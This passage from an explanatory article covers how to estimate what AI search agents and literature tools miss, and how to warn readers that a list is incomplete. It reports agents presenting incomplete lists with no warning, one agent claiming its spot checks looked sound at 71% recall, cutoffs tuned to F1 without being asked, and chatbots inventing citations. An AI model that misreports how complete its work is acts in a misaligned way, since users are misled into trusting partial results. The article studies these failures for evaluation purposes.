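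The researchers then looked for documents that the searches had missed. For most requests, less than 2% of the database was relevant, so a random sample of the remaining documents would have contained very few relevant ones. The researchers instead sampled the subsets that seemed likely to contain many relevant documents. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing that they weren't ordinary search results.

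Across the 40 requests measured this way, recall averaged 20% and precision 79%. Only one of the 40 searches reached the 75% recall that the lawyers believed they were getting. The 20% is an upper limit, because the calculation leaves out any relevant documents outside the sampled parts.

About four in five of the documents the lawyers received were relevant, so they had no reason to suspect that others were missing. The missing documents used words other than the search terms. In one search for reports of an accident, people who were critical called it an accident, while those who may have been to blame wrote of an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". In another, "trap correction" also appeared as the "wire warp", the "shunt correction system", the "Roman circle method" and the "air truck". Blair and Maron spent more than 40 hours finding these names and stopped only because they ran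 out of time.

The size of the database made this worse. Some single words matched over 10,000 documents, so the searchers wrote queries that required documents to contain several words at once. Suppose a searcher has a 70% chance of thinking of each of five words, and each word has a 70% chance of appearing in a relevant document. If these chances are independent, a query that requires all five words finds 0.7¹⁰, or under 3%, of the relevant documents.

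Search by meaning avoids some of this, but GPT-6.1 Sol's hand-written rules in MExAS failed in much the same way. Checks this thorough are rare because they are expensive. This one took eight people six months and cost almost half a million dollars.

### AI search tools compared with systematic reviews

In medicine, researchers can check an AI tool's search with less work by comparing its results with the studies included in a systematic review. A systematic review is an attempt to find every study that bears on a question, usually by searching several databases and having people screen the results.

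In *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, Lau and Golder (2025) tested Elicit Pro, a commercial literature-search tool, on four completed reviews. Its lists had an average recall of 39.5%, compared with 94.5% for the original searches. Elicit's precision was higher, at 41.8% compared with 7.55%. Reviewers accept low precision to get high recall. For a review of breast reconstruction, they screened 6,308 records to find 41 publications.

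Elicit first selected the 500 papers it ranked as most relevant, then screened them against the review's criteria. The first step missed 91 of the 125 publications that the reviews included and Elicit didn't. Semantic Scholar, the index that Elicit searches, contained 76 of those 91, so the ranking and the 500-paper cutoff explain more of the misses than gaps in the index do. The screening rejected the other 34 publications, including one that met every criterion but scored 4.8 when it needed more than 4.8.

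ChatGPT's deep research mode, an agent that searches in many steps and writes a report, did about as well on a review of AI in dental implantology. Bencze, Sokolowski and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection*, had it search PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, with the same keywords as two human reviewers. It found 11 of the reviewers' 23 articles and invented two more. It took 19 minutes, while the reviewers took 13 and 15 hours.

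In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT-5 for exactly as many clinical studies as each of four cardiology reviews contained. It named 25 of the 59 studies in those reviews. Ten of its other citations were to studies that don't exist, but experts rated 12 others as relevant studies that the reviews did not include.

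The largest of these tests of chatbots used 20 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation known for rigorous reviews of medical evidence. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, put each question 12 times to each of three chatbots with web search. The table compares the results of all four studies.

| Tool | Reviews | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicit Pro, early 2025 | 4 | 39.5% | 41.8% |
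| ChatGPT deep research, May 2025 | 1 | 47.8% | 85% |
| ChatGPT-5 | 4 | 42% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5, ordinary chat | 20 | 63.1% | 64.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, ordinary chat | 20 | 37.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary chat | 20 | 17.3% | 69.0% |

The last three rows show what a casual user would get, because the prompt asked for individual studies on the question but not for all of them. Gemini named about four studies per answer, while the reviews included an average of 22, so it couldn't have scored much higher. Short answers explain only part of the gaps, though, because all 720 responses together still lacked 114 of the 442 included studies. The chatbots were also more likely to cite large trials. With each doubling in a study's number of participants, the odds that at least one response would cite it rose by 50%.

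Research agents did worse when the answer key was a set of papers that experts had cited. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best of seven deep-research agents found 20.9% of these papers. A retest with three newer agents raised the best recall only to 25.1%, and the gain came mainly from listing more papers, which lowered their precision.

One recent result is far more favourable. *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, a November 2026 conference abstract by Tang, Cappelleri and other staff of Pfizer and Elicit, reports a mean recall of 95.0% at the search stage across 888 Cochrane reviews. Elicit advertises that a single search achieves this recall.

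Screening can't explain the difference from the 2025 test, because even before screening, the 500 papers that Elicit selected in that test contained only 104 of the 195 publications in the original reviews, or 53%. The tool may have improved a lot, and the newer test may also have let it return many more papers. Tang and colleagues don't report how many papers the search returned or its precision. Without these, a recall of 95% is hard to interpret, because returning the whole index would give 100%. They also counted only studies with a working digital identifier, which probably leaves out some of the most obscure ones.

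The later steps lose studies too. The same abstract gives recall as 96.9% for screening abstracts and 99.5% for screening full papers. If the losses are independent, the whole process finds about 92% of the studies, close to the 94.5% that the original searches found in the 2025 test.

### Sampling the rejected pile

When nobody has answered a question before, and so there is no completed review to compare a search against, the searcher can still estimate recall if the collection is closed. The estimate comes from a random sample of the documents that the search rejected.

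Suppose a search of 100,000 documents has found 2,000 relevant ones and rejected the other 98,000. The searcher reads 1,000 of the rejected documents, chosen at random, and finds five relevant. If the sample is typical, 0.5% of the pile is relevant, or about 490 documents, and

recall ≈ 2,000 / (2,000 + 490) ≈ 80%

Another sample could easily have contained three or eight relevant documents instead of five. The 95% confidence interval for the relevant share of the pile runs from about 0.16% to 1.16%, or from about 160 missed documents to 1,140. Recall could therefore be anywhere from 64% to 93%, so reporting only "80%" overstates how precisely it is known. Halving the uncertainty requires reading about four times as many documents. If the searcher had read 4,000 and found 20 relevant, the range would be about 73% to 87%.

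A search may have missed many relevant documents even if a small random sample of the ones it left out contains none. *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, rechecked 50 random records it had not selected and found no eligible study, but notes that this doesn't establish perfect recall. If a random sample of n documents contains nothing relevant, the relevant share of the pile it came from is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 50 records, that limit is 6%. In the example above, 6% of the pile would be nearly 5,900 missed documents, almost three times as many as the search found. Supporting a claim of at least 95% recall there would require a random sample of about 2,800 documents with none relevant.

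The same review also illustrates a weaker check, which is whether a search finds studies the reviewers already know about. The review's search found 145 of 146. But the reviewers had developed their search terms using known studies that earlier searches had missed, so a high score was almost guaranteed. Other sources then supplied another 24 studies.

Errors in judging relevance matter more among the rejected documents than elsewhere, because so few of them are relevant. A model that wrongly accepts one irrelevant document in 200 would report about five relevant documents in a sample of 1,000 even if there were none. A person should therefore check the few documents that the model accepts. A reader who instead overlooks relevant documents makes the search seem more complete than it is.

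A small sample would have exposed some of the failures in MExAS. On the NLI collection, GPT-6.1 Sol missed 9,581 contradictions among the 287,696 pairs it rejected, or one in 30. A random sample of 300 rejected pairs would have contained about ten contradictions, enough to show that the agent had missed most of the answers.

### Comparing two searches

Nobody can sample the pages a search left out on the open web, because nobody has a list of all the pages. A second search can help estimate what the first one missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count wild animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many of the next catch are marked.

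Suppose one search finds 60 items, another finds 50, and 40 are on both lists. The second list then serves as a test of the first search, which found 40 of its 50 items, or 80%. If the first search also found 80% of all the items, its 60 items imply a total of 75. In general,

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m = 60 × 50 / 40 = 75

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the lists and m is the number of shared items. The two lists together contain 70 different items, so about five are missing from both.

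Estimating the total from the overlap between two searches works only if the items that one search finds are no easier than average for the other to find. Usually they are easier. Suppose there are 120 items, 60 easy and 60 hard, and each search has a 90% chance of finding an easy item and a 10% chance of finding a hard one. Each search then finds about 60 items, 54 easy and six hard. They share about 49, nearly all of them easy. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap gives 60 × 60 / 49, or about 73, which is 47 too low even though neither search influenced the other. Items that neither search can find, such as scanned pages without readable text, don't affect the overlap, so the estimate leaves them out.

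We can test the formula on the chatbot results because the Cochrane reviews included a known total of 442 studies. Over all their responses, Claude cited 236 of these studies and ChatGPT cited 303, with 212 in common. From these counts, the formula gives a total of about 337. The two chatbots together cited 327 studies, so the formula implies that they missed about ten, but they missed 115. The estimate puts their combined recall at 97%, when it was 74%. A shared bias, such as the one toward large trials that Liu and colleagues found, produces this kind of error.

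The estimate can also be too high. Two searches that cover different sources, such as one in English and one in Chinese, will share few items even when each is nearly complete for its own language. Failing to recognise the same item under two names also raises the estimate. In the first example, overlooking four of the 40 matches would raise it from 75 to 83. When the overlap is very small, one match more or less can change the estimate greatly.

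Even so, the method can correct an overconfident score. Lau and Golder calculated the recall of the original reviews by counting all the qualifying studies that either the reviewers or Elicit had found. This ignores studies that both missed, so it flatters the reviews. Treating Elicit's valid finds as the second catch gives lower figures:

| Review | Valid finds by Elicit | Also in the review | Estimated recall of the review | Published recall |
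|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaping | 16 | 14 | 88% | 96.6% |
| Physical activity | 13 | 12 | 92% | 98.0% |
| Fertility treatment | 36 | 32 | 89% | 92.3% |
| Breast reconstruction | 16 | 12 | 75% | 91.1% |

The estimates are rough because they are based on so few finds. For breast reconstruction, true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. But the estimates suggest that careful human searches miss more than a comparison with one other list shows, and that an AI tool with poor recall can still be useful for checking those searches.

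### Items that turn up only once

After many searches, the searcher knows how often each item has come up. If nearly everything has come up several times, the searches are probably running out of new items. If many items have come up only once, others have probably escaped by chance. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the statisticians' pioneer I. J. Good and the computer scientist Alan Turing, makes this precise. As Cohen, Katzir and Yehezkel (2018), in *Cardinality Estimation Meets Good-Turing*, write it, the chance that the next find is new is approximately

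P₀ ≈ E₁ / l

where E₁ is the number of items seen exactly once and l is the total number of finds, with repeats included. Suppose a set of searches produces 200 finds, which turn out to be 80 different items, and 20 of those came up only once. The chance that the next find is new is then about 20/200, or 10%.

A 10% chance that the next item found will be new could come from nine missing items that are about as easy to find as the 80 known ones, or from 900 that are each a hundred times harder to find. The chance therefore doesn't tell us what share of the items is missing. Cohen and colleagues, who want to count the different items in a stream of data such as network traffic, treat the two as equal, which is correct only if the missing items are about as common as the ones already seen. The estimate is more useful for deciding whether another search is worthwhile than for working out how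 many items exist.

The finds also have to be independent draws from the same source. An agent that remembers its earlier results and avoids them will find almost every item only once, so the estimate of how many are missing will be far too high. An agent that keeps returning to the same pages will find the same items many times, so the estimate will be close to zero even if many are missing. In the drug searches described earlier, GPT-5.2 got stuck in this way, while another system using the same model kept finding more. Several runs with no shared memory come closer to being independent, but they can still miss the same items.

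### Estimating what a model has not listed

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, apply this idea to lists from a model's memory. Their method, KnowSum, has five steps:

1. Ask the model the same thing many times. For mathematical theorems, they made 30,000 requests for 20 names each, and for human diseases 3,000 requests for 50 names each.
2. Check every name against outside sources, such as Wikipedia for theorems and a standard catalogue for diseases, and discard the ones that don't exist.
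3. Merge different names for the same thing, such as "Theorem of Pythagoras" and "Pythagorean theorem".
4. Count how many items came up once, twice, three times and so on.
5. Estimate how many new items would come up in another 100 times as many answers.

For the last step, let n₁ be the number of items seen once, n₂ the number seen twice, and so on, and let t be the number of times the original sample is repeated, here 100. The estimated number of new items is

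h₁n₁ + h₂n₂ + … + hₖnₖ, where hₛ = −(−t)ˢ · P(Bin(k, 1/(t+1)) ≥ s)

The last factor is the probability of at least s successes in k trials that each succeed with probability 1/(t+1). Without it, each item seen once would add 100 to the estimate, each item seen twice would subtract 10,000, and each item seen three times would add a million, so small chance differences in the counts would dominate the estimate. With the factor and k = 6, these weights shrink to about +5.8, −14.3 and +19.0. The estimate is then much more stable, but adding or removing a single item can still change it by up to 19. Li and colleagues choose k from 6, 8 and 10 by testing which predicts held-out data best.

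The table shows results for five of the nine models, all from 2025 or earlier. Only items with the word "theorem" in their name count as theorems.

| Model | Theorems listed | Estimated total | Diseases listed | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 1,777 | 7,564 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 868 | 1,064 | 523 | 706 |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 589 | 1,096 |
| Mistral 7B | 753 | 1,194 | 859 | 1,276 |
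| Qwen2.5 7B | 444 | 1,162 | 763 | 763 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo listed more theorems than GPT-4o, but its estimated total is lower because fewer of its theorems appeared rarely in its answers. Li and colleagues conclude that models typically express only 20–50% of their estimated knowledge, but the individual results range from 19% to 100%.

Some of the estimates can't be right. Li and colleagues estimated totals for all the diseases in the catalogue and for anatomical diseases, the subset that affect a particular part of the body. For Mistral 7B they got 1,723 anatomical diseases but only 1,276 diseases of all kinds. For DeepSeek-V3 they estimated 241 theorems but only 203 mathematical concepts, a category that includes the theorems, and the estimates for Gemini 1.5 Flash have the same contradiction. Extrapolating to 100 times the data seems to go too far for differences between models to mean much.

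KnowSum also assumes that every answer is a random draw from a fixed distribution, so it estimates what the same prompt would eventually produce, not everything the model has stored. Tests by Calderon and colleagues showed that a model may supply a fact in one context and fail to recall it in another. If a model would recognise a disease from its symptoms but never names it in a list, the counts contain no evidence of it.

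### Estimating gaps in a knowledge base

Someone who inherits a database usually can't repeat the searches that filled it. Razniewski and colleagues describe several ways to estimate its recall anyway.

The most direct way to estimate what a search has missed is to find a published total. If the published number of Nobel Prize in Physics winners is 218 and the database has 200 of them, its recall is about 92%. If the database already has 218, software that adds entries automatically should reject any further candidate. This method is only as reliable as the published total.

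Other methods use only the data. One is capture-recapture again, in which researchers compare random samples of an award's winners, or the winners in two databases, and estimate the total from the overlap. It has the same weakness here, since databases built from the same websites will lack the same people. Researchers can also track how quickly a list of winners grows. If it has almost stopped growing, it may be nearly complete, or its editors may have lost interest.

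Another method is to check single entries for missing details. Most prize-winning physicists have academic degrees, so an entry without a university is probably incomplete. This check shows which entries to look into, but not how many people are missing from the list entirely.

None of these methods works for a set without clear edges, such as Albert Einstein's hobbies.

### When to stop reading

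In legal and medical reviews, software often ranks documents so that people can read the most promising ones first and stop before reading them all. Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, tested how much reading this saves. They had GPT-5 rank 144,120 abstracts from the searches behind 25 Cochrane reviews, using each review's criteria and one example of an included study.

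The top 15% of the abstracts contained 79.4% of the papers with the main results of included studies. But a person reading down the ranking would have to read 89% of the abstracts before reaching the last of these papers, and 96% before reaching the last supplementary publication, such as a protocol or an interim report. ASReviewLab, a program that updates its ranking as people accept and reject abstracts, put 89% of the included publications in the first 500 abstracts of each review. Sung and colleagues stopped there, so it is unknown how many more abstracts people would have to read to find the other 11%. They conclude that people still have to read all the abstracts to find every study.

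A reviewer who accepts less than perfect recall needs a rule for stopping. Many people stop after a long run of irrelevant documents, but this guarantees very little about how many relevant ones remain. If one in 200 of the remaining documents is relevant and they come in random order, there is a 78% chance that the next 50 are all irrelevant and a 37% chance that the next 200 are. In the earlier example, one in 200 meant that 490 relevant documents were still missing.

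The target method does give a guarantee. The reviewer first reads random documents until ten relevant ones have turned up. These are the targets. The reviewer keeps them secret from the ranking software, then reads down the ranking until all ten have come up again. Stopping with less than 70% of the relevant documents would require all ten random targets to fall within that 70%, which has a probability of less than

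0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028

The reviewer can therefore be about 97% confident that recall is at least 70%, however poor the ranking is. A poor ranking means the reviewer has to read more. With GPT-5's rankings of the main-results papers, the chance that ten random targets would all be in the top 15% is only 0.794¹⁰, or about 10%.

Finding the targets also requires reading many random documents. In a collection of 100,000 documents with 2,490 relevant ones, the reviewer would have to read about 400 to find ten targets. To be 95% confident of 95% recall, the reviewer would need 59 targets, which would take about 2,400 random documents. If only 100 of the 100,000 were relevant, finding even ten targets would take about 10,000 random documents.

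Another option is to sample the rejected documents and stop if the estimated recall is high enough. The reviewer has to plan the sampling in advance, because repeated checks make a false pass more likely. Suppose each check has a 5% chance of wrongly passing an incomplete search, and the reviewer takes a new sample after every batch and stops at the first pass. Ten independent checks then have a 40% chance of at least one false pass.

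These guarantees apply only to the documents the reviewer started with. In the four reviews Lau and Golder used, Elicit found 11 qualifying publications that the original searches had not identified, so screening every abstract from those searches would have missed them.

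## Saying that a list may be incomplete

Someone who receives an incomplete list can search further, but only if they know it is incomplete. People usually assume a list is complete unless they are told otherwise, so a system that doesn't warn them can mislead them even when every item on its list is right.

### Why a bare list reads as complete

In an example from *Pragmatic Meaning and Non-monotonic Reasoning* (Schulz and van Rooij, 2005), Ann asks who passed an examination, and Bob answers "John and Mary." Bob's words mean only that these two passed, but Ann will normally also conclude that nobody else did. Linguists call this exhaustive interpretation.

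The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* describes a theory by the linguists Groenendijk and Stokhof in which a question stands for its one true exhaustive answer. "Who is coming for dinner tonight?" might stand for the answer that only Paul and Nina are coming. Two different exhaustive answers can't both be true, so by this theory a list of 14 contracts contradicts a list of 15, even if the longer list includes all 14.

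Schulz and van Rooij derive the reading from what listeners assume about speakers. Suppose Bob answers only "Mary", and Peter also took the examination. Bob may know that Peter passed, know that Peter failed, or not know either way. Ann reasons in two steps:

1. She assumes that Bob tells her everything relevant he knows. If he knew that Peter had passed, he would have said so.
2. She assumes that Bob is as well informed as his answer allows. This rules out the possibility that he doesn't know about Peter.

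So Peter must have failed. If Bob says "As far as I know, Mary", he withdraws the second assumption, and Ann can conclude only that Bob doesn't know of anyone else who passed.

A search agent can report every item it found and still have missed some, and the reader will conclude that there are no others. Xiang (2021), in *Relativized Exhaustivity*, observes that a cooperative speaker who isn't fully informed marks the answer as partial, either by adding something like "I don't know who else did" or by ending with a rising intonation. Without such a mark, the answer misleads. Typed text has no intonation, so a search system has to say in words that its list may be incomplete.

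Some questions don't call for a full list. If Ann asks who has a light and Bob says "John", she won't conclude that nobody else has one, because she needs only one lighter. How complete an answer should be depends on the purpose of the question. In one of Xiang's examples, a student asks who can sign a document. "Your mentor" is enough if the student only wants a signature, but a student who wants to know the regulations needs all three people who may sign. Xiang also argues that for "can" questions, only an answer that names a single option avoids being read as exhaustive. Someone who names two of the three coffee places nearby seems to have named them all. A search system's list usually has more than one item, so it may be read as complete too.

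The wording of a number changes what people infer from it. If someone asks who passed an exam, "three students" suggests that no more than three did, while "at least three students" does not. But Schulz and van Rooij point out that "at least three students" can still suggest that nobody except students passed. Listeners also infer which group the answer covers. If a manager asks who was at a meeting, "John and Mary" may mean that they were the only employees there, or the only rivals from other companies, depending on what the manager is known to care about. A report of "at least 14 contracts" allows for more in the folder that the agent searched, but the reader may still assume that no contracts outside that folder qualify.

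### What agents admit

Zhang and colleagues checked whether the agents in MExAS gave any such warning. They read the final messages from the 300 runs on half-size collections and sorted them into three groups. Some messages said that the result might be incomplete or that some documents had not been checked. Others mentioned only a limitation of the method, such as keyword filtering or sampling. The rest mentioned neither. The table shows how many of each agent's 100 messages fell into each group.

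| Agent | No warning of any kind | Only a limitation of the method | Possible gaps admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 | 27 | 72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94 | 0 | 6 |

The two agents that ran in Codex did not acknowledge any gaps in 184 of 200 runs, although they found only 63% and 70% of the answers on average. The prompt asked for an answer file but not for a report on gaps, so the audit shows what agents volunteer. The answer file held only document labels and had no place for a warning. A program that read only that file would get the list without anything the agent had said about it.

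Fourteen of the 16 Codex admissions came from the 20 runs on NLI, the collection of statements and passages, where the two agents had their lowest or nearly lowest recall, 20% and 26%. In one of these messages, the agent disclosed that it had individually reviewed only 6,150 of 145,478 records, or about 4%. The other two admissions came from FEVEROUS. On CaseHOLD, the collection of court passages, recall was also very low, at 24% and 34%, but Codex made no admissions in any of the 20 runs. A Codex message that doesn't mention gaps is therefore no evidence that its list is nearly complete.

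Opus 5.5 has the opposite problem. It mentioned some limitation in 99 of its 100 runs, while its average recall ranged from 34% on CaseHOLD to 97% on Evidence Inference, so a reader can't use the presence of a caveat to tell whether recall was low or high. The 72 stronger admissions might be more useful if they came mostly from runs with lower recall, but Zhang and colleagues didn't compare the messages with each run's recall.

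The audit also can't show how often agents warn needlessly. According to the answer keys, only Opus 5.5 on the MedQA+ patient notes reached 100% recall, so almost every list was incomplete and almost every warning was true. To be useful, a warning has to be less common on complete lists than on incomplete ones. Suppose half of a system's lists are complete. If the system warns on every list, a list with a warning still has a 50% chance of being complete. If it warns on 90% of the incomplete lists and 20% of the complete ones, a list with a warning is incomplete 82% of the time, and a list without one is incomplete only 11% of the time.

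### Whether the warnings are accurate

Zhang and colleagues describe several runs in detail, and some of the final messages contain claims that can be checked against the answer keys. They chose these runs to illustrate search strategies, so the runs are not a representative sample.

On the full programming collection, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote that it had created a file with 97 record labels. It had found 22% of the rejected programs. Opus 5.5 returned 501 programs from the same collection, with a note that the true number was probably somewhat higher. According to the key, the true number was 305, and Opus 5.5 had found all but 11 of them.

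On half of the MedQA+ notes, Opus 5.5 returned 172 notes and said it might have missed a few more errors, and it had missed three. It also said that 30 to 40 of the 172 were borderline, but the answer key counts 85 of the 172 as wrong. In a run on BioDEX, the collection of medical papers, it explained how it had chosen its cutoffs and said its spot checks looked sound, but its recall was 71%. The statement about spot checks was worse than no comment, because it gave the reader a reason to trust an incomplete list.

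Research on single answers suggests that hedging in general is a weak sign of error. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that language models hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones. Of the hedged answers, 64% were wrong, compared with 40% of the unhedged ones. The models' hedges had an AUROC of 0.56, which is the chance that a random wrong answer carries a stronger hedge than a random right one, counting ties as half. A useless signal scores 0.50 and a perfect one 1.00.

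Unlike these hedges, which were about whether an answer was right, a completeness warning is about what the answer leaves out. Omissions may be harder to judge from the answer alone, since nothing in the list shows that a contract is missing. But an agent has a record of what it searched and read, so it has better evidence for a warning than a model answering from memory.

### When an agent's judgement doesn't decide when it stops

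An agent may judge its evidence correctly but not act on that judgement. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, tested this with search tools that they could make fail. Each question came with ten paragraphs, two of which held the necessary facts, and the agent could take eight actions. When the tool failed, it returned paragraphs from an unrelated question. After each result, the researchers asked the agent, in a copy of the conversation, whether the result was useful, so that asking didn't affect the original run.

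When the researchers asked, the agents called the failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time, but most kept searching anyway. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped and answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and chose to answer only one. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

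To find out what does make agents stop, Zhang, Wan and colleagues compared runs at the same step. Their measure is

Δ = P(stop | every result so far was useless) − P(stop | the latest result was useless, but an earlier one was useful)

where the agent itself does the judging. If an agent stops because useless results have piled up, Δ is positive. If it stops because of the number of steps, Δ is zero. A negative value means that it stops more often when it has found something useful earlier. The table shows Δ for four open models under different conditions. The rule in the last two columns is to answer after five useless results in a row.

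| Model | No extra instruction | Told the step limit | Told the rule | Software enforces the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.11 | −0.18 | −0.31 | +0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.02 | −0.10 | +0.09 | +0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.06 | −0.20 | −0.18 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.07 | 0.00 | +0.08 | +0.33 |

The rule almost guarantees the positive values in the last column. Enforcing it also raised the share of correct answers for all four models and for Claude Haiku 4.5, which is more informative. Telling the three smaller models their step limit made them answer mostly on the last permitted step. When the researchers doubled the limit, these models made about twice as many searches with a failing tool but did not answer more questions correctly.

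The agents in this experiment searched for too long, while the Codex agents in MExAS stopped too early. Each question also had a single answer, most of the models were small, and the failures were artificial. Claude Sonnet 5, the strongest model tested, partly took the evidence into account without help. Still, the experiment gives a reason not to assume that a search ended because nothing was left to find. An agent may have stopped because it ran out of steps, so a list should come with the reason the search ended.

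The software that runs an agent can enforce a stopping rule without relying on the model to follow it. It could also improve warnings by counting the files the model has read and adding that number to every answer.

### What grading rewards

Language models may fail to warn that a list is incomplete because tests don't reward such warnings. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students in an exam that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who is 20% sure of an answer expects 0.2 points from guessing and nothing from leaving it blank. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it doesn't know. Because most prominent benchmarks work this way, developers who train for high scores also train for guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue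 that the main benchmarks should change their scoring, because adding a few tests for false statements won't be enough while the others still penalise uncertainty.

Tests that give partial credit can still reward guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) discusses WildBench, a test that grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. WildBench's scoring guide suggests that "I don't know" earns less than a fair answer with minor false claims.

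Grading is only one of several explanations. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also cites a proof that no language model can be right on every possible input, and evidence that the people who rate answers during training prefer ones that agree with them. If the proof applies, developers can reduce errors but never eliminate them, which makes disclosure more important. The same paper cites findings that larger models can judge fairly well whether their own answers to multiple-choice questions are right, so models may often have the information needed for a warning but not give one.

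The scores for lists don't change when a system warns that its list may be incomplete. Suppose that 20 items qualify and two systems return the same 15, all correct. One presents them as the full list, and the other adds that about five are probably missing. Both get an F1 of 0.86, fail on exact-set accuracy, and have a count error of 5. A system that declines to give a list gets zero.

F1 also rewards guessing at individual items. If a list of s items has c correct ones and the answer set has g, then F1 = 2c / (s + g). Adding an item that has a probability p of being correct changes the expected score to

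2(c + p) / (s + 1 + g)

which is higher than before whenever p is more than half the current F1. For the list of 15, the threshold is 0.43, so adding an item that is more likely wrong than right can still raise the expected score.

On BioDEX, Opus 5.5's sub-agents scored how likely each paper was to qualify, and Opus 5.5 set the cutoffs at 0.35 or 0.4, where it expected the highest F1. The prompt had asked for every qualifying article and hadn't mentioned F1. Someone who wanted every article would probably have preferred a lower cutoff, with the doubtful papers in a separate group. On NLI, the pairs that the sub-agents had marked as doubtful made up 31% of the final list, and the answer file didn't distinguish them from the rest.

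A benchmark with an answer key could reward accurate warnings by asking the system for the probability q that its list is complete. A standard penalty, the Brier score, is (q − y)², where y is 1 for a complete list and 0 for an incomplete one. Suppose 30% of a system's lists are complete. If it always answers 100%, its average penalty is 0.70. If it always answers 30%, the penalty falls to 0.21. If it answers 90% for the complete lists and 10% for the others, the penalty is 0.01. This scoring would reward a system for giving the same accurate warning with every list, but would reward it more for distinguishing complete lists from incomplete ones.

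### A poor statement and a good one

Suppose a company asks an agent how many of its 620 supplier contracts renew automatically. Of these, 40 are scanned pages that the search can't read. The agent searches the rest for six phrases such as "automatic renewal", reads the 90 contracts that match, and finds 12 that qualify. It then reads 100 contracts picked at random from the other 490 readable ones and finds two more, which use different words.

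A poor answer would be:

> Fourteen of your supplier contracts renew automatically. The full list is below. The results may not be exhaustive, so it's worth checking any important information.

This answer does contain a warning, but the same words would fit any list, and "the full list" contradicts them. The reader can't tell whether one contract is missing or 50, or what to check. A better answer would be:

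> At least 14 of the 620 contracts in the supplier folder renew automatically, and the total is probably higher. This counts contracts that renew unless someone gives notice, in the versions saved on December 1, 2026. The search covered 190 contracts: 90 that matched six phrases about renewal, and a random 100 of the 490 other readable ones. Two of those 100 renew automatically. At that rate, the 390 readable contracts still unread contain about eight more, for a total of about 22. Because the sample is small, those 390 could contain none or as many as 29. The estimate leaves out the other 40 contracts, which are scans without readable text. A full count would require reading the 390 contracts and converting the scans to text.

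The first paragraph gives the number with its limits, so someone who stops there won't take 14 as the total. It also explains how the agent understood the question, which models rarely do unprompted. Some questions in *Wrong with Confidence* left out who or what they were about, and models stated an assumption or pointed out the missing context in only 6% of the answers they attempted. Here, a reader who also wants contracts that renew only after both sides agree will see that the count excludes them and covers only one folder.

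The number of contracts read should come from the record of the run, which is safer than relying on the model's account. A program can calculate it, as in Zhang and colleagues' work on the MExAS agents. Reporting coverage isn't enough, because the 190 contracts are 31% of the folder and the agent may have found well over 31% of the answers. The estimate needs a separate basis, which here is the random sample. If it came from comparing two searches, the statement should add that such estimates are often too low.

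The last sentence lets the company decide whether the remaining work is worth doing. Reading 390 contracts may cost very little with a cheap model, or a lot if a lawyer does it.

An answer like this takes longer to read, and people may skip the details, so it makes sense to put the lower bound in the first sentence and the method after it. The user study by Ghosh and colleagues found that people recognised more wrong counts when they saw some of the items or the source text, but it didn't test warnings about missing items.

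### Lower bound, total or no number

An agent can say "at least 14 contracts" when it has confirmed 14 different ones and hasn't checked everything else. The claim depends on precision, because if two of the 14 don't qualify, or one appears twice under different names, the true number may be below 14. Opus 5.5's list of 501 rejected programs wouldn't have justified "at least 501", because only 294 were correct according to the key. An agent should leave doubtful items out of the lower bound and list them separately.

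A plain total is justified when the set has a clear boundary and something establishes that the list covers all of it. A reliable source may publish the complete list or the number, or a program may count every row in a complete table. If the total comes from a published source, the answer should name the source and its date. Reading a whole collection can also justify a plain total, but only if the reading is accurate. The MExAS agents recognised about 93% of the qualifying documents when they had only 100 to judge. If the folder has 22 qualifying contracts and an agent has an independent 93% chance of recognising each one, it will find all 22 only about 20% of the time, even after reading every contract. Unless a second check has covered the contracts it rejected, the agent should report "22, from one reading of all 620 contracts".

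Sometimes the agent should give no number. If the company asks how many of its contracts are risky, the agent first has to ask what counts as risky. If it is searching the open web and cannot find out how much it missed, it can offer the items it found but should call them examples, because readers will otherwise take a list of 14 as complete. It should also decline to give a total if an important source failed to load, since the count would cover only the remaining sources.

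Whether an estimate is enough also depends on what the number is for. For a rough budget, "at least 14, probably about 22" may be enough. If the company has to cancel every automatic renewal before the end of the month, an estimate won't help, because it doesn't identify the missing contracts. The agent should then hand over the 14 it has found and keep reading.
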